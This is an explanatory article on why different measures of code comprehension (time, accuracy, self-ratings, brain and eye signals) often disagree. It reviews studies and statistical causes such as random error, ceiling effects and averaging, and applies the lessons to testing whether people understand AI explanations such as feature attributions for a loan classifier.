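# Why Measures of Comprehension Disagree, and What This Means for Testing Whether People Understand AI Explanations

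## What it means to measure understanding

Researchers have several ways to measure how well a programmer has understood a piece of code. According to *Source Code Comprehension* (Wyrich, 2023), the few studies that compare these measures mostly find no correlation between them. A study's conclusion about which code is easier to understand, or which explanation of an AI system works better, can therefore depend on which measure the researchers chose.

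Programmers spend an estimated 30 to 70 percent of their working time understanding code, which is why researchers have been running experiments on code comprehension since the late 1970s. A typical experiment gives people some code and a task, then scores their performance. Explainable AI (XAI) is a younger field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions. Researchers in this field also have to measure understanding, to check whether explanations help people understand.

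Understanding is hard to measure because nobody can observe it directly. Wyrich imagines a museum visitor who has never programmed looking briefly at a printed page of source code. He senses a rhythm in the lines and announces that he now understands. A programmer would doubt him, but could settle the matter only by getting him to do something and watching the result. Psychologists use the word *construct* for something that people can only infer from behaviour.

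A comprehension measure therefore has two parts, a task and a way of scoring it. "Say what this program prints" is only a task. It becomes a measure when the researcher also chooses what to record, such as the seconds taken or the share of right answers. Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, reviewed 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019 and concluded that almost any scoring rule can go with almost any task. In one of the experiments they describe, Hofmeister and colleagues asked developers to find a defect in short snippets whose variable names were full words, abbreviations or single letters. They scored the task by the time taken, and developers were fastest with full words. Hofmeister's team could have kept the same task and counted how many people found the defect, or asked them how hard the search had been.

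### Four families of measure

Take this short function, written in the programming language Python:

```python
def f(orders):
    total = 0
    n = 0
    for q in orders:
        if q > 0:
            total = total + q
            n = n + 1
    return total / n
```

The function receives a list of how much each client ordered this month. It adds up the numbers above zero, counts them, and divides the sum by the count. For a list of 4, 0 and 8, it returns 6, the average over the two clients who ordered something, rather than 4, the average over all three. Suppose the task is to say what the function returns for that list.

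*Time* is the number of seconds from when the snippet appears to when the person answers. Researchers take a short time as a sign of good understanding, and some count only the times of people who answered correctly.

*Answer accuracy* is the share of questions a person answers correctly. Here an answer of 6 counts as correct and an answer of 4 does not. Some form of correctness appears in 70 of the 95 papers that Wyrich and colleagues surveyed, but researchers measured it in quite different ways. Some counted right answers, while others counted the variable names a person could recall, counted the failed attempts before a success, or had a judge mark a free-text summary.

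A *self-rating* is the person's own report, for instance a number from 1 to 5 for how well they understood the function or how hard they found it.

*Physiological signals* are recorded from the body while the person reads. An eye tracker records how often and how long the person looks at the line beginning with "if". A brain scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, from which researchers infer which regions are active and how strongly. Neither recording includes the person's answer, 6 or 4. More than a quarter of the surveyed papers from 2010 to 2019 used such signals.

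Suppose one reader answers 4 after ten seconds and rates her understanding 5 out of 5, while another answers 6 after a minute and rates his 3. The first reader does better on time and self-rating, but the second does better on accuracy. A researcher who had collected only one of these measures would not have noticed the conflict, and 37 of the 95 papers measured comprehension in only one way.

### Knowing the steps and knowing the purpose

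Even two tests of answer accuracy can give different results, because their questions may be about different things. One reader may trace the function line by line and arrive at 6 without noticing that it computes the average order among clients who bought something. Another may see the purpose at once but miss that the function divides by zero and crashes in a month with no orders.

Cognitive scientists call the picture of the program in a reader's head a mental model. The psychologist Nancy Pennington distinguished two kinds. The *program model* covers what the code does and in what order. The *situation model* covers what the program is for, in terms of the real things it deals with (here clients and their orders), and how data pass through it to serve that purpose. These are the current names. Pennington's original report, *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension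 of Computer Programs* (1986), calls the program model the "textbase", a term from research on how people read prose.

Her second experiment gives some support to the distinction. Forty professional programmers spent 45 minutes with a 200-line program that kept track of the space for cables in a building, then answered 20 yes-or-no questions from memory. They did best on questions about the order of events and noticeably worse on questions about the program's purpose. They then had up to 30 minutes to modify the program before answering a second, matched set of questions. This time they made the fewest errors on questions about the program's purpose and data, and more on the order of events. A test that covered only the order of events would have shown much less progress than one that covered only purpose. The extra time may explain part of the shift, but Pennington suspects the modification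 task itself, because the shift was larger among programmers she had asked to think aloud.

In the same experiment, the error rate depended heavily on the scoring rule. The stronger half of the programmers got about 40 percent of the answers wrong when Pennington used their explanations to rule out lucky guesses, but 25 percent when she scored only their yes or no answers. A companion report, *Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986), adds that the best readers kept linking passages of code to the cables and buildings they stood for, while the poorest tended to stay on one level, either the text or the real-world objects. A test confined to one level could therefore overstate how well some of the weakest readers understood the program.

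### Comprehension as whatever the task measures

Wyrich complains that researchers had no definition of comprehension to help them choose between such tests. Hardly any study defines the term, so by default "code comprehension is what the experimental tasks measure". Unless researchers say what their measure is supposed to capture, they cannot argue that it is a good one, and anyone who wants to pool the results of many studies cannot tell whether those studies were about the same thing.

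He defines comprehension as both the "intentional act" of working out what source code means and the "degree of accomplishment" a person reaches in doing so. That meaning includes at least what the code does, what it should do, and what its author intended. For the function above, a question about the list 4, 0, 8 tests whether a person understands what the code does, while a question about whether it should handle a month without orders tests whether they understand what it should do.

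The definition also covers both an "act", the process of working the code out, and an "accomplishment", the state the reader ends up in. Brain scans and eye tracking record the process, while questions asked afterwards test the state. Wyrich also distinguishes comprehension, a property of the person, from comprehensibility, a property of the code. He argues that someone who records only how long people take to find a bug is probably learning about the code's comprehensibility and can't say much about any one person's mental model.

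Wyrich deliberately recommends no particular measure and allows all four families, including self-assessment. A researcher whose measures conflict can use his definition to ask whether they were aimed at different things, but if they were aimed at the same thing, the definition gives no way to decide which one to believe.

### From code to a loan decision

Suppose a bank uses a classifier, an AI system that sorts loan applications into "approve" and "reject". The classifier rejects an application and provides a *feature attribution*, an explanation that scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. The attribution might show that two late payments contributed heavily to the rejection, existing debt contributed less, and income barely mattered.

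All four families of measures can also be applied to AI explanations. A researcher can show people a new application with its attribution and ask them to predict the classifier's decision, a test called *forward simulation*, then record the share of correct predictions or the time people take. The researcher can also ask people to rate how well they understand the system, or track their eyes to see whether they look at the bar for late payments.

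A program's text determines what the program does, so a careful enough reader can always work out the answer. A feature attribution, however, is a simplified account of a system the reader cannot see, and it may be wrong. Its *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what drove the output, and someone can understand an unfaithful explanation perfectly and still misunderstand the system. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, encountered this problem when scoring participants' descriptions of the rule an AI system followed. A participant could accurately describe what the explanation highlighted and still be wrong about the rule, because some of the highlighting was in the wrong place. So a low score may result from the reader's mistake or from a flaw in the explanation. In the same study, participants' predictions and self-ratings correlated only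 when the explanations were fully correct.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Explainable AI has its own answer to the missing definition. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose to treat understanding an AI system as being able to do certain things with regard to it, and they sort these abilities into six clusters. Their running example is a system that ranks job applicants, but the loan works just as well:

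- *Recognizing*: knowing that the output "reject" means no loan.
- *Assessing*: judging whether the rejection was reasonable, or rested on something it should not have, such as ethnicity.
- *Predicting*: saying in advance what the classifier will do with a given application.
- *Intervening*: finding what to change in order to get a different result, whether in the application or, for a developer, in the classifier itself.
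- *Explaining*: putting into words what caused the decision or how the system works.
- *Designing*: being able to specify such a system from its components up.

The later abilities tend to be harder (intervening and explaining share a level), but the ordering is loose. Someone may be able to explain why a loan was rejected but know too little about lending to judge whether the rejection was appropriate. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) draws a broader distinction between "enabledness", knowing how to do or decide something, and "comprehension", knowing that something is so.

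One objection is that abilities are only signs of understanding. A person might understand the classifier but lack the words to explain it, while another might repeat an explanation without grasping it. If there are only two possible outputs, random guessing would predict about half the decisions correctly. Speith and colleagues grant that abilities may not capture all of understanding, but reply that their account only has to be useful for research. They say that repetition and luck are faults in a test, which researchers can catch by asking for the explanation in other words or for predictions across a range of altered cases. That seems a fair reply for experiments. The drawback is that they rule out self-ratings as evidence, because a self-rating cannot separate the feeling of understanding from the ability, and Wyrich disagrees with them on this point.

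If they are right, we should expect some disagreement between measures, because predicting and explaining are different abilities and a person can have one without the other. But the account does not explain why two scores for the same ability, such as the speed and the accuracy of one set of predictions, should disagree. It also has to be stated carefully. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for systems that explain themselves, turns it into a formal condition on which a person understands something if and only if they have "one or several" of the relevant abilities. If we read that condition literally, an applicant who can make sense of the word "reject" meets it. Test designers therefore have to specify which ability they want to measure.

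### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers also have to state how closely their test of understanding is meant to match real use. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the three-level scheme that much of the field still uses.

*Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users on the real task. Loan officers would work with the classifier's explanations, and the researcher would check whether they caught more of its errors. The baseline is how well people do with explanations written by other people. *Human-grounded* evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task so that members of the public can take part. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the output (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the output to flip. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people and instead computes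 a stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation mentions. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this level is most fitting once human experiments have validated the stand-in. Baer and colleagues note that most computer science work on explanations relies on computed scores and that user studies are comparatively rare.

The levels do not correspond to the four families, so two studies at the same level can measure quite different things. For example, asking people to pick the better of two explanations records an opinion, while forward simulation counts correct answers, yet both are human-grounded.

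### What a correlation looks like

Researchers usually report how well two measures agree as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. If each person is a dot on a chart, with their score on the first measure along the horizontal axis and their score on the second along the vertical axis, the correlation measures how closely the dots follow a straight sloping line. The middle column below assumes that scores on both measures follow a bell curve.

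| Correlation | Of 100 people in the top half on one measure, how many are in the top half on the other | The dots on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, as with a coin toss | a cloud with no slope |
| 0.3 | about 60 | a wide cloud with a slight tilt, easy to miss by eye |
| 0.8 | about 80 | a clear sloping band, with some people well off it |

Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other, which is 9 percent for 0.3 and 64 percent for 0.8. A correlation of 0 rules out only a straight-line trend. If the fastest and slowest readers did badly and those in between did well, time and accuracy would be closely related, but their correlation could still be near 0. Short times are supposed to mean good understanding, so if time and accuracy agree, the correlation between seconds taken and questions answered correctly is negative.

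## How far measures of code comprehension disagree

Few experiments on code comprehension compare one measure with another. Of the 95 papers Wyrich and colleagues reviewed, 37 used a single type of measure, 36 used two, 15 used three and four used four. The other three did not quantify comprehension. The most common pair was accuracy and time, used in 23 papers. *Validating the Threats to Validity in Program Comprehension Experiments* (Muñoz Barón, 2022), a master's thesis on the same 95 papers, found that 47 of them used several measures and analysed each one separately.

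*On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) extends the survey to papers published by late March 2026. In the extended survey, 80 studies measure accuracy (up from 70), 50 measure time, 37 use self-ratings and 30 use physiological signals. A study with several measures is counted under each. Only six studies combine measures into one score, such as the time a person takes to reach a correct answer.

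### Five studies against two

The claim that measures mostly fail to correlate rests on a small number of studies. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and colleagues (2023) searched for these studies in *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* because they doubted that researchers had evidence for the worries they routinely list at the end of their papers. The 95 papers they examined contained 409 mentions of something that might undermine the results, and only 31 of those mentions cited evidence. The choice of comprehension measure was the third most common worry, after participants' programming experience and program length.

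For each of these three worries, they searched the literature and graded the evidence using a scheme that the software engineering researcher Wohlin modelled on how criminal law weighs evidence. A study scores 5 if it examined the question as its main subject or in depth, 4 if it covered the question alongside something else, and 3 if it did so with further weaknesses in its methods. Claims with little or no data behind them score 2 or 1. A minus sign marks evidence against the claim. The claim here was that common comprehension measures do not correlate, so a study that found no correlation received a plus. Two researchers scored each study and settled their differences by discussion.

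Of the 285 papers screened, seven qualified, compared with 49 for programming experience. Five support the claim, with scores of 5, 5, 5, 4 and 3. Two contradict it, both with a score of −4.

The appendix to Muñoz Barón's thesis gives the reason for each score, and these reasons make the result look closer than five to two. Three of the supporting studies compared time with accuracy and found no clear relationship. Both contradicting studies made the same comparison and found one. So the count is three to two for the pair of measures that researchers use most. The other two supporting studies used brain or eye signals, and one of them also found a small, non-significant correlation between time and accuracy. The thesis describes the other study inconsistently. According to the main text, it compared signals with time and accuracy, but according to the appendix, it compared self-rated difficulty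 with blood oxygen and the length of eye fixations.

Both contradicting studies appeared before 1990. One tested people who had never programmed, and the other used cloze tests, in which participants fill in missing parts of the code. Their age and unusual designs are weak reasons to dismiss them, because one of the supporting studies is from 1988 and another tested only how well people recalled variable names. Muñoz Barón and colleagues looked for a feature of the experiments that explains why measures correlate in some and not in others, but found none. They recommend a dedicated study of the question and, until one is done, care in combining results from different measures.

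A tally like this is good evidence that researchers cannot treat the measures as interchangeable, since in several experiments scores on one measure were a poor guide to scores on another. Researchers can learn little from it about how weak the relationship usually is, because it gives no average correlation and groups together findings as different as "no strong correlation", "only small correlations" and "no statistically significant effect". A non-significant result is compatible with a correlation of zero, but in a small experiment it is usually compatible with a moderate correlation too. With 34 participants, the median in the survey by Wyrich and colleagues, and one pair of scores for each, a researcher would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about six times in ten.

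The grading scheme also fit this question poorly. Its definition of strong evidence requires studies that "show significant results", and a study that finds no correlation has none. No contradicting study reached −5 in any of the three searches. Muñoz Barón and colleagues point out that researchers often have trouble publishing negative results, which could explain this for the other two worries. For comprehension measures, that bias would instead favor the contradicting studies, because they are the ones that found a correlation. If journals do reject null results, measures fail to correlate more often than the tally suggests.

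In an experiment reported in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), participants searched code for mutations, small errors that the researchers had planted. Participants' ratings of their own comprehension were significantly related to the time they took per mutation found. The researchers call this only a hint of a connection, and say they cannot be sure that finding planted errors measures comprehension.

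### One code metric, several verdicts

A meta-analysis of a popular code metric suggests that the conclusions studies reach depend on which measure of comprehension they use.

*Cognitive Complexity* is a score that a program computes from the code alone. The software company SonarSource introduced it in 2017 to flag code that developers would struggle to understand, and it is now a default in the company's code-checking tools. Each loop, condition or other break in the straight-line flow adds a point, and nesting one inside another adds more. The function that averages clients' orders scores 3, because the loop adds one point and the condition inside it adds two.

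Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, tested whether the Cognitive Complexity metric tracks how understandable code is. They used data from ten earlier experiments, with 427 snippets and about 24,000 individual evaluations. They averaged people's scores for each snippet, correlated the averages with the metric within each experiment, and then pooled the correlations. They had meant to answer a single question but split it into five because nobody knew how the different measures of understandability relate to one another.

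| What people's understanding was judged by | Experiments (snippets) | Sign expected if the metric works | Pooled correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 (327) | + | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Self-ratings (high = easy) | 4 (203) | − | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Accuracy | 6 (269) | − | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Brain signals | 1 (12) | − | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| Time and accuracy combined | 6 (269) | + | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |

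A researcher would call the metric a success based on the timings alone, but would probably drop it based on the accuracy scores alone. In one experiment, people gave more correct answers about the code the metric scored as more complex. Muñoz Barón and colleagues conclude that the metric reflects "at least some aspects" of understandability. They suspect that people spend longer on difficult snippets, which keeps their accuracy up.

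The combined score multiplies a snippet's relative time by its relative shortfall in accuracy, so its correlation of 0.40 may reflect time more than accuracy. The zero for brain signals is very weak evidence because it comes from a single experiment with 12 snippets. More importantly, the rows draw on different experiments. Only four collected usable self-ratings, while nine collected times, so some of the gap between 0.54 and 0.29 may come from differences in the snippets and participants rather than in the measures. Few of the snippets were complicated, and only two of the ten experiments included any that scored above 15, the threshold above which SonarSource's tool reports a function as too complex.

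The meta-analysis also does not directly show how the measures relate to one another. Two measures can each correlate with a third variable and still have almost any correlation with each other. Even if the figures for time and self-ratings had come from the same set of snippets, the correlation between the two could still be anywhere from −0.96 to 0.65.

### Asking engineers which code is hard

A researcher choosing between measures needs a standard to judge them by. Arvan and colleagues used the considered opinion of experienced engineers, and asked which of the common measures, when taken from students, matched it. They had also considered giving the same tests to students and professionals and comparing the scores, but rejected the idea because agreement would show only that a measure gives similar results for both groups, and the measure might still have little to do with comprehension.

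They chose eight Java methods from large open-source projects. Each was 18 to 22 lines long and could be understood without knowing the rest of the project. The easiest, according to the engineers, checks whether a project name is valid. One of the two hardest computes an angle from two coordinates and handles several special cases. They kept the original variable names but removed comments that would have revealed what the code was for.

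Five professional engineers, four with 10 to 20 years of experience and one with more than 20, ranked the snippets from easiest to hardest to understand. They followed the Delphi method, a way for experts to reach a joint judgement without letting the most senior or most talkative person decide it. In the first round, each engineer described what every snippet does, ranked all eight (with ties allowed) and gave reasons. In the second, they read anonymous summaries of where the others had disagreed and why, and could change their rankings. In the third, they debated the remaining conflicts in an anonymous online forum.

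Eight snippets make 28 pairs. The engineers disagreed on the order of 13 pairs after the first round and four after the third. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Arvan and colleagues then averaged the five rankings into one.

Forty-four computer science students from two American universities each worked through all eight snippets in a random order. For each snippet, they read the code, summarised what it does, predicted its output for a given input, answered a question about its syntax, and rated how difficult the snippet and the task had been. For the project-name snippet, they had to say what the method returns for the text "al_" and whether a certain variable appears in a condition. This produced 14 measures: nine timings, three accuracy scores and two ratings. For each measure, Arvan and colleagues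 averaged the students' scores on each snippet and ranked the snippets by that average.

They used Kendall's tau-b, a correlation coefficient for rankings, to compare these rankings with the engineers'. It is the number of pairs of snippets that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. It ranges from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical. The last column below gives the number of matching pairs, calculated from tau.

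| Measure taken from the students | Tau-b with the engineers' ranking | Pairs in the same order, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to predict the output | 0.86 | 26 |
| The same, correct predictions only | 0.79 | 25 |
| Time to write a summary | 0.71 | 24 |
| Rated difficulty of the task | 0.64 | 23 |
| Rated difficulty of the snippet | 0.50 | 21 |
| Time spent reading before the questions | 0.50 | 21 |
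| Time spent deciding how to rate the task | 0.18 | about 16 |
| Time to answer the syntax question | −0.21 | 11 |
| Accuracy on the syntax question | −0.37 | about 8 |

Tau is usually smaller than the ordinary correlation for the same data, so these numbers make the relationships look weaker than ordinary correlations would. For scores that follow a bell curve, a tau of 0.50 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.71, and 0.64 to about 0.84.

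Arvan and colleagues describe their results inconsistently, and the conversion helps show which description fits better. Their introduction lists subjective ratings among the measures with "weak" correlations, but their results section calls the same ratings moderate. "Moderate" is the better word for 0.50 and may understate 0.64. The students' ratings of task difficulty matched the engineers on only one pair fewer than their summary-writing times did, and the correlation for those times is clearly not weak.

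The task seems to matter at least as much as the scoring method. Time is a very good measure of comprehension on the output question and a bad one on the syntax question. This is plausible because a student can check whether a variable appears in a condition by scanning for its name, without understanding the code. Arvan and colleagues use this result to question older findings. In 2016, for instance, Asenov and colleagues tested richer ways of displaying code by timing and marking answers to yes-or-no questions about its structure. Their participants may have become quicker at spotting structural features without understanding the program any better. Other experiments combined scores on syntax and behaviour questions into a single total, which could hide a real effect on comprehension.

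### How much eight snippets can settle

Eight snippets are thin evidence for Arvan and colleagues' conclusion that future studies can "confidently" use the time people take on output questions as a measure of how understandable code is. With so few snippets, ordering one more pair correctly raises tau by 0.07, and the best measure beat the runner-up by only one pair. The engineers split on one pair, with two on each side and one calling it a tie, but the combined ranking still had to put one of the two snippets first. Two untied rankings of eight items must agree on at least 23 of the 28 pairs to pass the usual test of significance, and only the top five measures passed. The broad contrast between the output and syntax timings is much more certain than the exact order near the top. It also held when Arvan and colleagues combined the engineers' rankings in other ways or used each engineer's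 ranking separately.

The accuracy scores also depended on which questions each snippet happened to get. Each had only one output question and one syntax question, drawn at random from a list of candidates. If a hard snippet got an easy question, its accuracy score would make it look easy. The summaries avoided this problem because every snippet had the same instruction, but two people marking the same summary on a five-point scale agreed only moderately. Accuracy might do better against the same benchmark if a study asked several questions per snippet and marked summaries more consistently.

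Using the engineers' ranking as the yardstick may also have favoured time. The engineers ranked the snippets by how difficult they seemed, and nobody timed the engineers reading them. Judging difficulty is close to judging effort, and effort takes time. A snippet that everyone eventually gets right after a long struggle counts as hard for the engineers but easy on accuracy. If the engineers had ranked the snippets by how likely a colleague was to misread them, a different measure might have won. One result counts against this worry, which is that the students' own difficulty ratings trailed three of the timings. The students were answering almost the same question as the engineers, so their ratings should have come first if the yardstick simply favoured whatever resembled it most.

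The engineers' agreement also depended partly on the procedure. Before they saw one another's reasons, they contradicted each other on almost half the pairs. They may have agreed later because they noticed things they had first missed, or because some of them gave way, though anonymity makes giving way less likely. Arvan and colleagues say they tested the measures' *reliability*, which in measurement theory usually means freedom from random error. Agreement with experts is closer to validity (whether a measure captures what it is supposed to capture), and it is good evidence of validity only if the experts' judgement is sound.

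The study gives only indirect evidence of whether the measures agree with one another, because Arvan and colleagues compared each measure with the engineers. Reading time and rated snippet difficulty both have a tau of 0.50, so each conflicts with the engineers on seven pairs. The two measures agree perfectly if those are the same seven pairs, but their correlation is zero if they are fourteen different pairs.

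For some measures, however, the published figures are enough to show disagreement. The difficulty ranking from output timing conflicts with the engineers' ranking on two of the 28 pairs, and the ranking from syntax timing conflicts with it on 17. The two timings must therefore conflict with each other on at least 15 pairs, so the correlation between them is slightly below zero at best, even though both come from the same students working on the same code.

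Time and accuracy also seem to have responded to different things. Students became faster as the session went on, by about seven seconds per snippet on the output question, but their accuracy did not change significantly. Those who rated themselves as stronger programmers than their classmates gave more accurate predictions and summaries but were not reliably faster. The first pattern is solid, but the second needs more caution because it comes from 50 tests that linked students' backgrounds to their scores. Five were significant, and chance alone would produce two or three.

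All the correlations in the table compare snippets, using averages over 44 students. When Arvan and colleagues ranked the snippets by each student's scores separately, the order of the measures stayed much the same, but the correlations were lower and varied more. So although average time ranks the eight snippets almost as five engineers would, time may be a much poorer guide to what any one student found difficult.

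## How noise and averaging change a correlation

Two measures of the same thing can correlate weakly for purely statistical reasons. If luck affects people's scores, or if the questions are so easy that nearly everyone gets them right, the observed correlation will be lower than the real one. Averaging scores before correlating them can raise the observed correlation, sometimes by a lot. A researcher who finds a weak correlation has to check for these effects before concluding anything about understanding.

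### What random error does

Suppose a group of people read a piece of code, answer a four-question quiz about it and rate how well they understood it. A reader who understood the code may still misread a question, and one who didn't may guess right. Ratings vary too, since the same person might choose 3 on one day and 4 on another. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variation that does not come from random error of this kind. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, writes it as a ratio of variances:

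reliability = true differences between people ÷ (true differences between people + random error)

Researchers cannot observe the true differences, so they usually estimate reliability by correlating people's scores from two sittings of the same test or from two halves of one test.

Random error makes two measures look less related than they are, which statisticians call *attenuation*. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of the effect in 1904:

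observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Say the quiz has a reliability of 0.5, the rating has a reliability of 0.6, and the true correlation between them is also 0.6. The observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or 0.33. The variation the two measures seem to share falls from 36 percent to 11 percent.

A longer quiz would help, because real differences between people add up over many questions while lucky and unlucky answers partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a test with *k* equally good questions, if one question alone has reliability *r*:

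reliability of *k* questions = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

In the example, one question has a reliability of 0.2, so four questions have 0.8 ÷ 1.6, or 0.5.

| Questions in the quiz | Reliability of the quiz | Observed correlation with the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.46 |

Even a perfect quiz would not bring the correlation up to 0.6, because the rating would still be noisy. Real tests also tend to become more reliable as trials are added. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* reports this pattern in data from over 250 people who completed a battery of tasks over several days. But researchers may need to test people in more than one session to get a score that stays stable over time.

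The choice of participants adds another kind of uncertainty. With 44 people, as many as Arvan and colleagues tested, an observed correlation of 0.33 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.57. Such a study could not rule out that the quiz and the rating are almost unrelated, and the interval would also exclude the true value of 0.6. With 300 people and the same observed correlation, the interval would narrow to about 0.22 to 0.43, which still excludes 0.6. To get closer to 0.6, the researcher would have to make the quiz or the rating more reliable.

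### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A correlation depends on differences between people, so it shrinks if a test cannot register those differences. This happens when a quiz is so easy that most people score near the maximum (a *ceiling effect*) or so hard that most score near the minimum (a *floor effect*).

A correlation can shrink even without random error. Suppose skill and self-rating correlate at 0.6, both follow a bell curve, and everyone above a certain level of skill answers a question correctly while everyone else gets it wrong. If half the people are above that level, the correlation between the answer and the rating is 0.48. If 95 percent are above it, the correlation is 0.28. If everyone answers correctly, the correlation can't be calculated because the answers don't vary.

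*An Exploratory Comparative Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children* had this problem when it compared two intelligence tests in a group highly gifted at mathematics. The group averaged 16.6 on an arithmetic test with a maximum score of 19, so the test's correlations with other tests were probably too low. On yes-or-no questions, the floor is 50 percent because people would score that by guessing. Correlations can therefore disappear when scores are near 50 percent, which is a risk for forward simulation with a classifier that has only two outputs.

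Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, advises researchers to choose code that is neither too easy nor too hard for their participants, and to check this in a pilot study. The code's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. One of his easy examples has 22 lines but only increases a vehicle's speed up to a maximum. One of his hard examples has 11 lines and counts the 1s in a block of binary data, using operations that some programmers have never learned.

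*Code Comprehension Confounders* (2021) studied how well intelligence and personality predict code comprehension. It used only snippets of easy to moderate difficulty and scored only the correctness of answers. The paper recommends repeating the experiment with a wider range of snippets. If many participants found the snippets easy, intelligence may predict comprehension better than the study's correlations suggest.

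### Clear effects and poor rankings

A measure that has worked well in experiments may be bad at telling people apart. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave students seven well-known psychological tasks and repeated them about three weeks later. In one of these, the flanker task, people press a key to show which way an arrow points while other arrows above and below it point the same way or the opposite way. People are slower when the arrows conflict, and experimenters consistently find this effect.

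Nevertheless, the size of a student's slowdown in one session did not predict its size in the next session well. In the first group of students, the slowdown had a reliability of only 0.40, although the response times had reliabilities of 0.74 with matching arrows and 0.66 with conflicting ones. Across the seven tasks, the reliabilities of the main scores ranged from 0 to 0.82.

In a hypothetical experiment on variable names, good names save each reader about 10 seconds. The true saving has a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 3 seconds across readers. Overall reading time varies more, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, and random error adds a standard deviation of 8 seconds to each timing. Each timing then has a reliability of about 0.86. To get a reader's saving, the researcher subtracts the time with good names from the time with poor names. This cancels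 the differences in overall reading time but leaves the random errors of both timings, so the reliability of the saving is only 0.07.

With 44 readers, this experiment would almost certainly show that good names help. If the researcher then correlated each reader's saving with a perfectly reliable measure, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.15. When everyone responds to a change in much the same way, its average effect is easier to detect, but the differences between people that a correlation depends on are small.

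Krajcsi argues that this is not strictly a paradox. How easily an experiment detects an average effect depends on the *sum* of random error and true differences between people, because both scatter the scores, whereas reliability depends on their *ratio*. The sum of two numbers does not determine their ratio, so a task can be good at detecting an average effect but unreliable, or the reverse.

For a correlation across people, Krajcsi recommends more trials or a more varied group. University students tend to be more alike than other people their age, which lowers reliability even if the test and its random error stay the same. Arvan and colleagues report that about 90 percent of code comprehension studies from the 2010s included students. Correlations across people in those studies may therefore be lower than they would be in a more varied group.

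A better task can also improve reliability. Kucina and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, redesigned several tasks of this kind so that people had to process the conflicting information. A flanker task and a combination of two others then measured differences between people reliably in under 100 trials each, compared with the 720 trials Hedge and colleagues had used for their flanker task.

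### What each dot stands for

A correlation also depends on its *unit of analysis*, which is what each dot on the chart represents. The dots can be people, snippets or single attempts by one person at one snippet. In this invented example, four readers answer ten questions about each of three snippets:

| | Easy snippet | Medium snippet | Hard snippet | Reader's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 20 s, 8 right | 50 s, 6 right | 80 s, 4 right | 50 s, 6 right |
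| Reader B | 20 s, 10 right | 50 s, 8 right | 80 s, 6 right | 50 s, 8 right |
| Reader C | 40 s, 8 right | 70 s, 6 right | 100 s, 4 right | 70 s, 6 right |
| Reader D | 40 s, 10 right | 70 s, 8 right | 100 s, 6 right | 70 s, 8 right |
| Snippet's average | 30 s, 9 right | 60 s, 7 right | 90 s, 5 right | |

In the bottom row, time and accuracy agree perfectly across snippets. The longer a snippet takes, the fewer questions people get right, and the correlation is −1. In the last column, readers A and B are equally fast but differ in accuracy, as do C and D, so the two measures don't agree across readers and the correlation is 0. Across the 12 individual attempts, the correlation is −0.79. All three correlations correctly describe the same data.

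Researchers should compare averages for each snippet or explanation if they want to know which is easier to understand, and compare readers if they want to know who understood. Wyrich draws a similar distinction between the comprehensibility of code and a person's comprehension of it. If two measures agree about which snippets are easier, that is only weak evidence that they agree about which readers understood, and vice versa.

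Averaging also cancels random error, so correlations between averages tend to be higher even when the true relationship is the same. The Spearman-Brown formula applies to averaging over people as well as over questions. If one student's times have a reliability of 0.2 for ranking a set of snippets, the average times of 44 students have a reliability of 0.92. This helps explain why Arvan and colleagues found lower correlations for individual students than for averages.

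### Two large collections of usability data

Usability researchers, who study how well people can use a product, have much more data on this problem than code comprehension researchers do. They usually record similar measures, which are the time people take, the errors they make, whether they complete the task and how satisfied they say they are.

In *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) requested the raw data from 386 studies published between 2003 and 2005 and received usable data for 73. They grouped the measures into effectiveness (mostly errors), efficiency (mostly time) and satisfaction. The average correlation was 0.25 between effectiveness and efficiency, 0.20 between efficiency and satisfaction, and 0.16 between effectiveness and satisfaction, each with a margin of about 0.06. These correlations are weak, but for each pair of measures, more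 than 80 percent of the studies had a correlation in the expected direction. The correlations did not change significantly with task complexity.

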